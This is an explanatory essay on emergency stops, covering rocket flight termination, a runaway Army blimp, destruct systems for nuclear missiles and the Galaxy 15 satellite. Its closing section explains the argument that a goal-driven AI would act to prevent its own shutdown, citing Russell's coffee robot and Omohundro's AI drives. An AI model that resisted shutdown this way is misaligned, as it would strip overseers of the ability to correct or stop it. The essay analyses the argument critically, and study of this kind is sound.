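On Starship's seventh flight, on 16 January 2025, the upper stage broke up after the ground lost contact with it. The booster had already separated and flown back to the launch site. About two minutes into the upper stage's burn, cameras showed a flash near one of its engines, and sensors then detected a leak. Fires followed, all but one of the engines shut down, and the last data reached the ground just over eight minutes and 20 seconds into the flight. SpaceX gives this account in SatNews' *New year. New ship. New lessons* (2025).

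When contact ended, the flight had not yet broken any of the destruct rules, and the on-board system was "fully healthy". The ship broke up about three minutes later, during its descent. SpaceX concluded that the system had triggered on its own and that the ship had broken up as expected. The company had no data from the ship for those three minutes, so this conclusion must rest on other evidence, such as the time and manner of the break-up. The conclusion is plausible because the system did not need the radio link to trigger.

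Without a station further along the flight path, an officer on the ground could not have sent Starship Flight 7 a destruct command, even after correctly deciding to do so. The debris came down over the Turks and Caicos Islands, as Wall reported in *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'* (2025). The islands are roughly 2,600 km from the launch site, far beyond the horizon of any transmitter in Texas.

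On-board termination also differs from a keep-alive signal, at least as SpaceX describes this flight. Losing contact did not stop the ship, and the system acted only when the flight broke a rule. Space.com's *SpaceX reveals why its Starship Flight 8 Ship exploded* describes loss of contact as the trigger on the eighth flight, in March 2025. The two flights may have worked differently, but perhaps more likely the article merges two events into one.

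SpaceX said that all the debris from the seventh flight fell within the "pre-planned Debris Response Area". The FAA said in its statement on the accident that it activates such an area only when debris falls outside the airspace it closed before launch. Controllers then have to clear aircraft out of the way while the pieces are coming down. Several aircraft holding outside the area asked to divert because they were running low on fuel. The FAA had no reports of injuries and confirmed one report of minor damage to a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos. Kelvin Coleman, who headed the FAA's commercial space office at the time, told ProPublica that the risk from the 2025 accidents had been "within the acceptable limits of our regulations". He also thought that, with more launches coming, officials should look hard at their tools for fitting launches into the airspace.

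The ship was moving at several kilometres a second when it failed, so its debris was going to travel a long way whatever the unit did. A destruct command can end the thrust and break up the fuel tanks, but it cannot remove the speed the vehicle already has. The FAA responded by closing more airspace in advance. The aircraft hazard area grew from about 885 nautical miles for the eighth flight to about 1,600 for the ninth, reaching past the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos. The ninth flight also failed, but this time all the debris landed inside the designated areas.

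### A balloon without batteries

An automatic stop spares people from deciding during an emergency, but they still have to maintain the equipment beforehand. The US Army had two large radar balloons at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, part of JLENS, a system meant to detect cruise missiles. Each weighed 7,000 pounds and was held by a Kevlar tether just over an inch thick. On 28 October 2015 one broke away and drifted into north-eastern Pennsylvania, where it came down in woodland, according to NORAD's *Update on JLENS Operational Exercise* (2015), a press release from the US and Canadian air defence command.

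The Army blimp that broke loose in 2015 carried a device that should have deflated it automatically and brought it down within two miles, but it flew for hours. Fighter jets followed it, controllers rerouted airliners, and its trailing tether damaged power lines, cutting off electricity to 35,000 people. Investigators found that nobody had installed the device's backup batteries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army's runaway blimp in 2015* (2016). Michael Kucharek, a military spokesman, confirmed to the newspaper that this had stopped the device from working.

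The tether also carried the balloon's electricity, so when it broke, the balloon apparently lost its main power supply just when it needed to deflate. This made the batteries essential, although they were officially a backup. While the tether was intact, nothing about the balloon's behaviour would have shown that they were missing. Unlike a conveyor belt's stop button, which is tested each time someone presses it, a device that operates only after a breakaway needs deliberate inspection.

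The tether broke after a chain of smaller failures over 13 hours. A tube for measuring air pressure inside the balloon malfunctioned, and the ground crew did not detect or deal with it. As a result, the fans that should have kept the balloon inflated did not start, and the pressure fell. The balloon swung broadside to the wind, gusts of up to 69 mph bent its tail fins, and the strain became too great for the tether. The Army's investigators blamed design, human error and procedural problems, according to DSIAC's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Says JLENS Program Will Fly Again* (2016). The Pentagon withheld their full report and would not say who should have installed the batteries.

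### Rules that nobody can overrule

If a rocket carries only an autonomous destruct system, people on the ground can watch the flight but can neither order its destruction nor prevent it, even when the system itself is at fault. On 5 March 2026 the third Kairos, a small solid-fuel rocket from the Japanese company Space One, destroyed itself 29 km above the Pacific. Nobuhiro Sekino, the company's vice-president, said that "no significant abnormalities were found in the flight or onboard equipment" beforehand, according to GMA News.

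In August Space One announced that static electricity had built up on the rocket and had probably caused electrical noise, which briefly interrupted communication inside the safety system. The flight had lasted about 69 seconds, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). TECH+'s *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026) reports that a flaw in the reset function may have contributed. The interruption seems to have ended a flight that may otherwise have been normal. Space One plans better protection against static and equipment that tolerates more noise.

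A human veto might have saved this rocket, but it would have required a working radio link and a pause before the charges fired, during which a rocket that really was dangerous would keep flying. Engineers moved the decision on board largely because they could not count on having the link or the time.

Automation also removes less human judgement than it might seem to, because officers already worked largely from written rules. The officials who ended the first Electron flight in 2017 were following their procedures, but they were relying on faulty ground equipment. An onboard unit with its own sensors would not have needed that equipment and would probably have let the rocket continue. A launch company cannot pressure a computer in mid-flight to give its rocket a few more seconds. It can still argue for looser rules during planning, but others then have time to check them.

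An officer has an advantage over an on-board unit in situations the planners did not foresee. An officer who sees a crippled rocket approaching an inhabited island might destroy it sooner or wait a few seconds. An on-board unit can do this only if somebody thought of the island and wrote a rule for it.

The rules can also be based on wrong expectations of how the rocket will fly. The first Kairos destroyed itself in March 2024, five seconds after lift-off, when its termination system detected lower speed and thrust than expected, according to Space.com's *3rd time's the charm?*. Gizmodo attributed this to "anomalous flight settings". If the settings were at fault, the termination system followed its rules correctly, and the people who chose and checked the expected values before launch could have prevented the loss.

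## Nuclear missiles that cannot be destroyed after launch

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, ready to carry nuclear warheads to Russia in about half an hour. When the Air Force test-fires one without a nuclear warhead, the missile carries a destruct system, as other rockets launched from US ranges do. According to public accounts, the missiles on alert have no such system, so nobody can stop one after it leaves its silo. People have argued for decades about whether to add one. The main difficulty, which launch companies rarely face, is that an enemy would also want to use the destruct command.

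### Tested with a destruct system, deployed without one

Shortly after midnight on 1 November 2023, the unit that runs the Californian range ended the flight of an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*. The only reason the unit gave was an "anomaly", which means any unexpected event during a test. The Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* reported that the missile was "intentionally destroyed".

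The evidence about missiles on alert is less direct. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) says that nobody can recall or redirect them after launch, and that they have no self-destruct mechanism. The physicist Sherman Frankel said much the same in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), as did John Allen, a retired four-star general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024). US officials have confirmed it indirectly. In 1990 the Air Force and Navy were arguing against developing such mechanisms, which suggests that their missiles did not already have them.

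Bombers can turn back after takeoff. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the head of the US Air Force described a "Fail Safe" concept for them. Bombers could take off on a warning, but they would not continue to their targets without a further instruction. This works like a keep-alive signal, since the attack ends if no instruction arrives. A ballistic missile cannot turn back, so a similar system would need a way to destroy or disarm it.

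### What Frankel proposed

The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes three kinds of launch that a country might want to undo. An accidental launch results from a system error, such as a computer glitch. In an unauthorised launch, somebody deliberately fires a missile without the president's order. In a mistaken launch, the president gives the order in response to a false warning of attack.

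An accidental launch is conceivable. On 10 January 1984, a fault in the guidance computer of a Minuteman III carrying three warheads triggered a message that the missile was starting to launch itself. Security forces hurried to park a truck on the silo lid, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The officer in charge later said there had been no real risk. Still, parking the truck was an official procedure, and if it had failed to prevent a launch, a destruct command would have provided a second chance to stop the missile.

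Frankel's article deals mainly with accidental and unauthorised launches. His system would detect a launch, report it to a control centre, let someone there decide, send the destruct command, and tell other countries what was happening. Most rocket launches involve nothing like the last task. A country that sees a warhead approaching may retaliate before the warhead lands, so it has to be convinced that the warhead is gone. Frankel therefore thinks that disarming the warhead in flight, the simplest and cheapest method, cannot be the only one, because a disarmed warhead would look much like a live one to the country below.

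Only people with the authority to order a launch could order a missile's destruction. At lower levels, the crew that launched missiles would have to be separate from the crew that destroyed them, so that a rogue launch crew did not also control the destruct command. The system would therefore protect against a disobedient officer or a faulty computer, but not against a president determined to attack.

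Frankel gives no total cost, but he expects most of the money to go on satellites and on modifying the shells that carry the warheads. He suggests that Washington and Moscow could share the satellite launches. According to Cole's *Strategic Weapons* (2001), Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when Frankel wrote, later argued that self-destruct devices would be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against such launches. This is plausible because destroying your own missile by command should be easier than hitting it with another one.

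Frankel also argues that the United States had already promised something of the kind. In a 1971 agreement, it and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort after an accident to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this to a missile in flight. The agreement seems to support his case less than he suggests, since a promise to make every effort after an accident does not clearly require either side to build new equipment beforehand.

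### If an enemy had the command

The military objects that an enemy who obtained the destruct command could disarm the country that built it. Allen and Levin trace this objection to Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. The Air Force and Navy were still making this argument in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch*). Nunn, who favoured a destruct mechanism, summed up their case as "the adversary might find out how to do it and you lose".

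The strongest form of this objection holds even if theft is unlikely. An enemy with missile defences has to hit each missile separately, but one stolen set of codes might stop hundreds. The owner might not learn of the theft until its missiles failed. Nuclear deterrence also depends on what the other side believes, so an enemy that wrongly thought it had the codes might attack.

Frankel replies that guessing a code would be practically impossible, and that a country could keep the codes in several places so that no single theft exposed much of its force. He admits that no general principle can reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel therefore adds a "disable code". The destruct system would be active in peacetime and during a crisis, but leaders could switch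 it off permanently once they had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, so that an enemy could not exploit it.

This answers the objection fairly well for a deliberate war, provided the disable code works, but not for missiles launched on a warning that may be false. Frankel would leave the destruct system on for these because their owner may need to stop them, so only the secrecy of the destruct code would keep an enemy from stopping them too.

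Allen and Levin think the destruct codes can now be kept secret. They argue that officials have badly underestimated how well modern encryption and secure chips can protect a missile, and that the codes could be set just before launch. But the Union of Concerned Scientists cites a 2013 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that the US military could not defend with confidence against the most sophisticated cyberattacks. However, weak computer security also makes an unauthorised launch more likely, which is a reason to want a destruct system.

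The two risks are hard to compare because neither has much of a record. The United States put land-based missiles on alert in 1962, and by 2016 there had been no accidental, unauthorised or mistaken launch. If the risk were the same every year, 54 years without a launch would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an annual chance above about 5 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 0.054

The true figure is probably far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that. No record exists of how well a country can guard destruct codes for missiles on alert, because no country is publicly known to have had such codes.

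A country could limit how many missiles an enemy with stolen codes could destroy by fitting destruct systems only to missiles in silos. Leaders are under the most pressure to launch these on warning, because an attack could destroy them on the ground. About half of the active US arsenal is on submarines, which are much harder to find, so an enemy who had stolen every code would still face retaliation. But nobody could remotely destroy a missile launched from a submarine.

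The military's objection still partly holds. Good design can make theft of the command codes unlikely and limit the damage, but someone other than the owner could still use a remote stop, so an owner with enemies may reasonably decline one. The Air Force accepts a destruct system on a test missile because a hostile command during a test would destroy one unarmed missile, while a runaway missile could kill people on the ground. In a war, the Air Force would fear a hostile command more than a runaway missile.

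### Parts that fail

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea partly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. Range equipment has certainly ended some flights by mistake. But for a large force, occasional failures matter little. If each of 400 missiles had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying itself wrongly, the country would expect to lose

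400 × 0.001 = 0.4 missiles

in a launch of the entire force, which would hardly encourage an attacker. A design error shared by every missile would be much more serious, but the ranges have decades of experience with similar equipment, so this objection seems weaker than the fear of theft.

### Whether a stop makes launching easier

A president who could destroy a missile in flight might be quicker to launch it. The temptation would be greatest after a warning of attack, when time is short. The Union of Concerned Scientists says a US president would have at most 12 minutes, and probably much less, to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrived. The staff who check the warning are supposed to take no more than three or four minutes. During two past false alarms, staff reportedly took eight minutes and were relieved of duty.

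A destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check a warning, because they could launch first and keep checking while the missiles flew. Frankel counts this as an advantage because an enemy may doubt that any leader would launch on warning with so little time to think, and the extra time would make the threat more believable. But the threat would be more believable because leaders would be more likely to launch. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that US officials and analysts were already divided over launching on warning. Richard Garwin, a science adviser, thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior official under Reagan, attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

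Frankel also considers whether a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles to frighten an opponent, planning to destroy them before they landed. He dismisses this as unrealistic, given the previous 40 years of nuclear history. That history is weak evidence of what leaders would do if they could recall a missile, because leaders throughout that period knew they could not.

Suppose that without a stop, leaders would launch on 1 serious false alarm in 1,000. With a stop that works 95 per cent of the time, they become willing to launch on 1 in 50. The chance that a false alarm ends with missiles reaching their targets is then

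1/50 × 0.05 = 1/1,000

which is no better than before. A less reliable stop would lose its benefit with a smaller change in behaviour. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much more willing real leaders would become.

Even a destruct command that works perfectly might come too late, because the other country can see the missiles coming. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was false. Allen and Levin argue that if the Soviet Union had retaliated, its commanders would have discovered the mistake within minutes but would have had no way to undo it. With a destruct system, they might have destroyed their missiles in time. But American radar and satellites would already have detected the launch, and US leaders would have had a few minutes to decide whether to believe Moscow's promise to destroy the missiles. Frankel's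 plan for immediate notification would help, though a government that thinks it is under attack would find the notification hard to believe.

For mistaken launches, this may be the hardest objection to answer. It is weaker for accidental and unauthorised launches, because being able to correct a computer fault does not make one more likely, and a rogue officer presumably does not want the missile stopped. To prevent mistaken launches, the Union of Concerned Scientists instead proposes dropping the option of launching on warning and taking silo missiles off alert. This would give leaders more time before a launch instead of after it, and would not create a destruct command for an enemy to steal.

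### Locks before launch and two official reviews

In 1990 Nunn called for an official review of nuclear weapons safeguards, and the Pentagon set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, the committee's study group on remote destruct considered devices for all the main types of US nuclear missile, and later for bombs. It produced five options called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. "Active enable" sounds like the old rule for bombers, which continued only if ordered to, but much of the report is still classified.

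The committee also considered coded locks, which prevent a crew from launching without a code from higher command. The US had put such locks on its nuclear weapons overseas in the 1960s, but the Navy had resisted them. Frankel had found that retired submarine commanders, if forced to choose, somewhat preferred a destruct system, because it would not prevent a captain from firing. The Navy got the locks anyway, in 1996 or 1997. The government has not publicly explained why it chose them over a destruct system, but locks are cheaper, and an enemy who stole an unlocking code could not use it to bring down a missile in flight.

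Defenders of the present arrangements also emphasise safeguards before launch. An article from the Arms Control Association points out that the Air Force has teams look for ways to launch a missile without authorisation, and that its rules for nuclear software make it much easier to block a launch than to allow one. These measures do not prevent a launch that the president orders by mistake.

Congress ordered a second review in 2022. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) includes destruction after launch among the safeguards a country might consider, but the review's findings are not public. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had said nothing about the findings and that Congress had presumably not been briefed. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says Congress has been briefed, and NTI may be better informed because it worked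 with Congress to get the review ordered.

Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to include a way to disarm warheads in flight when it replaces the Minuteman III with Sentinel, a programme estimated to cost $140 billion. A new missile is probably the best opportunity to add one, because engineers would not have to modify hundreds of old missiles. In June 2026, NTI could still find little public information about what the first review had recommended on destruct devices or whether anyone had acted on it.

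## Galaxy 15 and the duty to be able to silence a satellite

The US armed forces have chosen not to fit a remote stop to the nuclear missiles they keep on alert. International rules, by contrast, require every satellite to carry a remote stop for its radio transmitters. In April 2010 Galaxy 15, a television satellite belonging to the company Intelsat, stopped acting on commands and kept transmitting for more than eight months. Intelsat knew where the satellite was and could send it signals, but none of them turned it off.

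### Why a satellite needs an off switch

Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. Somebody can unplug a faulty transmitter on the ground, but not one in orbit, and a satellite with solar panels may keep transmitting for years. Sputnik 1 stopped transmitting about three weeks after its launch in 1957 because its batteries ran down. Vanguard 1, which the United States launched in March 1958, had solar cells and transmitted until 1964. Radio hobbyists were still picking up Transit 5B-5, an American navigation satellite launched in December 1964, long after its operators had lost control of it.

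Frequencies are especially crowded in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 km above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays over one spot. Many satellites there use the same frequencies, and dishes on the ground separate them by direction. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a new set of rules from the agency that licenses American satellites, keeps the usual spacing of two degrees and requires each satellite to stay within 0.05 degrees of its assigned longitude. The orbit has a radius of 42,164 km, so one degree of it measures

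2π × 42,164 / 360 ≈ 736 km

Neighbouring satellites are therefore nearly 1,500 km apart, and each has a box about 74 km wide. A satellite that leaves its box with its transmitters on will eventually drift into the beams of ground dishes pointed at another satellite.

### "Immediate" and "definite"

The international rule is part of the Radio Regulations, a treaty overseen by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Article 22 Space services* requires satellites to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" (remote control) whenever the regulations call for it. The regulations set no time limit for "immediate". IARU's *Controlling Space Station Transmitters* (2010), guidance from the international union of radio amateurs, suggests that a satellite interfering with a service that protects human life should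 stop transmitting within a few minutes at most, and any other interfering satellite within a few hours.

The American rule, section 25.207 of the FCC's regulations, is worded differently. It accepts "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." as ways to stop a transmitter, and requires "definite cessation of emissions" without mentioning speed. The FCC's *Cessation of emissions* shows the same text in the 1997 edition, but the list is probably much older, since satellites in Sputnik's day commonly stopped transmitting when their batteries ran out. ITU conferences amended the Radio Regulations for space in 1963 and 1971, and the American wording may well date from that period.

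The ITU rule looks stricter because it lets somebody on the ground choose when the satellite stops transmitting. A satellite with a one-year battery could satisfy the American rule and still interfere with its neighbours for a year. But a command needs a working receiver, so an operator who wants to be able to stop transmissions both immediately and definitely probably needs a timer as well.

The FCC's new rules keep the American text almost unchanged and extend it to transmitters on the ground. They also require operators to secure satellite commands against unauthorised use, which addresses a milder version of the military's worry about stolen destruct codes. The FCC had not yet set an effective date when it adopted the rules in July 2026, and eCFR's *Title 47* (2026), the online edition of the regulations, still listed the old rules in mid-August.

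Regulators have to enforce a rule like this before launch because, as the FCC admits, an operator may find it technically impossible to correct a violation once the satellite is in orbit. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a circular to member governments, warned that designers of satellites using certain crowded frequencies might not be including the necessary devices systematically.

Much of IARU's design advice would be familiar to a rocket engineer. The stop command should have its own receiver and frequency, and should work without the satellite's main computer. Once off, the transmitter should stay off until ground controllers turn it back on, even if the satellite loses power in the Earth's shadow and then regains it. If a small satellite in low orbit has no room for a separate receiver, IARU suggests a timer that turns the transmitter off after roughly the length of one pass over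 a ground station.

### How long a command takes to arrive

Radio signals travel at 299,792 km/s. A command from directly below a geostationary satellite arrives after

35,786 / 299,792 ≈ 0.12 seconds

and one from the edge of the region that can see the satellite takes 0.14 seconds. An operator who notices a fault has to wait for the news to come down and the command to go up, which adds about a quarter of a second to the time spent deciding. The satellite is also always in view.

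Low satellites are much closer but spend most of their time out of sight. At a height h of 500 km, a satellite circles the Earth in about 94.5 minutes. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, a satellite that passes straight overhead is above a ground station's horizon for about

94.5 × arccos(R / (R + h)) / 180° = 94.5 × 22.0° / 180° ≈ 11.5 minutes

ignoring the Earth's rotation. If hills or buildings block the lowest 10 degrees of sky, this falls to about 7.4 minutes, and passes nearer the horizon are shorter still. The next chance comes at least 83 minutes later, and often many hours later, because the Earth's rotation carries the station out from under the orbit.

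IARU therefore recommends putting stations near the poles, where a satellite in a polar orbit comes into range more often. A station at the pole itself could reach it on every orbit, but for only 12 per cent of the time. One such station could meet IARU's limit of a few hours. To silence a satellite within a few minutes at any time of day, an operator needs stations around the world, or other satellites to relay the command.

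Mars is about 55 million km away at its nearest and 401 million km at its farthest, so a command takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. News of a fault takes just as long to reach controllers, so even if they decide instantly, between 6 and 45 minutes pass from the fault to the stop. When Mars is near its farthest, the Sun is nearly between it and Earth, and controllers usually stop sending commands for about two weeks. Equipment on board therefore has to handle anything urgent, much as it does on a rocket with autonomous flight termination.

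By these measures Galaxy 15 should have been one of the easiest machines in space to stop.

### The satellite that kept transmitting

Galaxy 15 stopped responding to the ground at 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, according to a timeline by Denig (2010). SpaceNews reported that it could no longer receive commands or send down data about its condition. Intelsat could no longer fire the thrusters that held the satellite at 133 degrees west, and the satellite began to drift east.

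Its payload of 24 transponders was still on. A transponder receives a signal from the ground, shifts it to another frequency and sends it back down at higher power. Industry officials called the situation unprecedented, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft*. The other operators were worried about the transmissions. A failed satellite that drifts without transmitting is mainly a collision risk, and Advanced Television's *‘Zombie’ satellite still a threat* (2010) described the chance of a collision in this case as small.

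A stop command can evidently reach a machine and have no effect, as happened with Galaxy 15. Intelsat had no trouble with the first three steps of a stop, from noticing the fault to sending the commands. The satellite was clearly still receiving radio signals from the ground, because its transponders kept relaying whatever arrived on their frequencies. But commands went through separate electronics, which no longer acted on them.

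On 3 May engineers instead tried to shut down the payload without relying on the command electronics, by sending a brief series of strong signals intended to upset the power system. The payload stayed on, according to the Space.com report *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*. Neighbouring operators had feared that this sort of attempt might permanently damage the satellite and make it impossible to recover.

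### Getting past the neighbours

The first satellite in its path was AMC-11, which belonged to the rival company SES and carried cable television for the United States. If the two satellites were close together, signals sent up to AMC-11 would also reach Galaxy 15. Both would then transmit the same programme down at slightly different times, and the two signals could interfere with each other.

Intelsat had already moved a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, into position to take over Galaxy 15's customers. After that nobody was deliberately sending Galaxy 15 anything to relay. The remaining task was to keep other companies' signals away from it, and the width of a dish's beam shows why this was possible. The main part of the beam is roughly 70λ/D degrees across, where λ is the wavelength and D the dish's diameter. These satellites received signals at about 6 GHz, a wavelength of 5 cm:

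4.5-metre dish: 70 × 0.05 / 4.5 ≈ 0.78°, or 0.39° either side of the target

11-metre dish: 70 × 0.05 / 11 ≈ 0.32°, or 0.16° either side of the target

Galaxy 15 came within 0.2 degrees of AMC-11 around the end of May. At that distance it would have been well inside the smaller dish's beam but just outside the main part of the larger one's, where the signal is weaker. So operators switched to larger dishes or pointed their dishes slightly off target, away from Galaxy 15. They also moved their satellites to keep some distance from it, and turned up the satellites' receivers so the ground stations could transmit at lower power. When Galaxy 15 reached another SES satellite in December, a US National Weather Service data feed went up from Hawaii instead, outside the area where Galaxy 15 could pick up signals.

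Galaxy 15 seems to have done no serious harm. It passed 15 satellites with "minimal interference", according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, and Clark (2010), in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*, wrote that operators had reported no significant disruptions. However, satellite companies have little reason to advertise small problems, and the Weather Service suspected Galaxy 15 of causing one outage in its feed.

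The other operators dealt with most of the danger while the satellite was still running. They could do this because it drifted slowly and predictably, averaging about 90 km a day, and because it produced no programmes of its own. If it had generated a signal on board, bigger dishes on the ground would not have kept that signal out of viewers' receivers. The approach also relied on months of cooperation between competitors, each of which had to adjust working equipment because of a fault in another company's satellite.

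### The battery runs down

Engineers expected the satellite to lose power eventually. Sunlight exerts a slight pressure that tends to turn a satellite, and Galaxy 15 held itself steady with reaction wheels, motor-driven flywheels that absorb the turning effect by changing speed, but only up to a limit. Clark explains that once the wheels reached that limit, the satellite would be unable to keep facing the Earth. Its solar panels would then turn away from the Sun, the batteries would drain, and the electronics would reset.

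Intelsat and Orbital Sciences, which built the satellite, first expected this in August, but the transponders were still on when the month ended. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) attributes the delay to time the satellite spent in the Earth's shadow, which put less strain on the wheels. The companies admitted in October that they were learning as they went.

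Galaxy 15 lost its lock on the Earth in mid-December. On 23 December, with its battery flat, the command unit reset and began accepting commands again, according to SatNews' *Intelsat… Control Gained Of Galaxy 15* (2011). Engineers immediately put the satellite into safe mode. It had been out of control for 262 days.

The loss of power ended Galaxy 15's transmissions and cleared the fault, much as unplugging a frozen computer does. Equipment on the ground could have been unplugged on the first day, but nobody could cut the satellite's power. Its battery was useless as a remote stop because nobody could choose when it would run down, or even predict it to within four months.

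It is harder to say whether the satellite broke the rules. It had equipment for turning off its transmitters by command, as the ITU requires, but that equipment failed. It arguably met the American rule, which lists battery life first among the acceptable devices. However, IARU's limit for ordinary interference is a few hours, and Galaxy 15 took about 6,300 hours to stop transmitting.

Intelsat tested the satellite at another position and returned it to 133 degrees west in April 2011. It also installed a software patch that was supposed to let controllers reach the spare command electronics if the same thing happened again.

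### The suspected cause

Space weather was the leading suspected cause of Galaxy 15's failure. USGS's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* describes a solar flare on 3 April that was followed by a cloud of hot plasma heading for Earth. Denig found that a large disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field began near the satellite 48 minutes before it failed, along with a sharp rise in particles known to build up electric charge on spacecraft. A sudden discharge could have disrupted the command electronics.

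On 20 April, Orbital Sciences blamed space weather, but by July it said it could not settle on a single root cause. Next TV reported that Intelsat's first review had ruled out solar flares. That finding is consistent with Orbital's April explanation if the review meant only the flare itself, and not the magnetic disturbance two days later. The timing makes space weather the best explanation, but this evidence is circumstantial and doesn't explain why the electronics stayed stuck instead of restarting by themselves.

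### August 2022

Intelsat lost command of Galaxy 15 again on 10 August 2022. This time the company concluded that space weather had probably locked up both baseband electronics units, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022). A spare unit, like a duplicate receiver on a rocket, is little help against a cause that disables both. Controllers got through by an alternative path on 14 August, but their commands failed again the next day for reasons Intelsat could not identify, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat’s Galaxy 15 goes rogue*.

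The satellite now had a timer. In a filing quoted by Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm*, Intelsat told the FCC that if no command arrived by 31 August, "the payload is programmed to shut off automatically". The payload shut off that day, 21 days after the fault began. Commands from the ground had in effect become a keep-alive signal. Intelsat presumably added the timer because no such automatic shutoff had worked in 2010.

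A three-week timeout is fast enough for an emergency stop on a satellite that drifts slowly. In 2010 Galaxy 15 took about eight weeks to reach its first neighbour, and in 2022 SpaceNews reported the shutdown before the satellite had entered anyone else's position. A timeout of a few hours could have cut off television customers every time a ground station had problems. The three weeks also gave engineers time to attempt a repair while the satellite was still earning money.

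### Silent but still moving

Galaxy 15 kept drifting after its payload shut down. SpaceNews quotes Intelsat as saying that its work with other operators now focused on avoiding a physical collision. Silencing a satellite stops its transmissions but does not change its speed, and there is almost no air at that altitude to slow it down.

Destroying it would usually make things worse. The pieces of a rocket destroyed soon after launch fall within minutes, but most pieces of a satellite stay in orbit. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a missile test and created more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. Two objects in low orbit can meet at 10 km/s, and at that speed a fragment of 1 kg has an energy of

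½ × 1 × 10,000² = 50 million joules

or about as much as 12 kg of TNT. Collisions in geostationary orbit would generally be slower, but fragments there would stay up more or less indefinitely. Operators can track one large dead satellite and move out of its way far more easily than they can avoid thousands of pieces.

The safest way to get rid of a low satellite is to steer it down into the atmosphere, where most of it burns up. The FCC requires operators to do this once a satellite's work is over. But steering needs a working command link, so a stop that switched off everything on board would leave the operator unable to remove the satellite. IARU's design avoids this by turning off the transmitter and leaving the command receiver on. Similarly, under the FCC's new rules, a company that loses its licence may no longer operate the satellite but must keep control of it until it has come down.

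## The argument that a capable agent would resist shutdown

Galaxy 15 kept transmitting because its command electronics had stuck. A well-known argument about AI predicts a different failure, in which the stop equipment works but the machine acts to prevent anyone from using it. The argument concerns an agent that includes its off-switch in its forecasts, like the delivery robot that valued a trip at 7 instead of 10 because somebody might stop it. The agent in this argument can also change the chance of being stopped.

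### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known example in his book *Human Compatible*. Somebody sends a robot to fetch coffee, and Russell points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). The argument needs four premises: (1) the robot has a goal, (2) it cannot reach the goal if somebody switches it off first, (3) it understands this, and (4) it can affect the switch or the person who uses it. If all four hold, the robot has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

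The argument does not depend on the robot wanting to live, and once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to prevent a shutdown is gone.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A conveyor belt has no goal. A chess program on a laptop arguably has one, but it evaluates only moves on the board and has no representation of the laptop's power button. A robot that cannot reach its switch, or influence anyone who can, cannot stop somebody from switching it off before it fetches the coffee.

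The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same argument about a robot that plays chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described "drives" that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design. He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), includes his reasoning about shutdown. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets people turn it off scores very low by the robot's own values. Omohundro applied this to every system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether programmers built it from neural networks or from hand-written rules. But he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was arguing for careful design and did not claim that every possible machine would resist.

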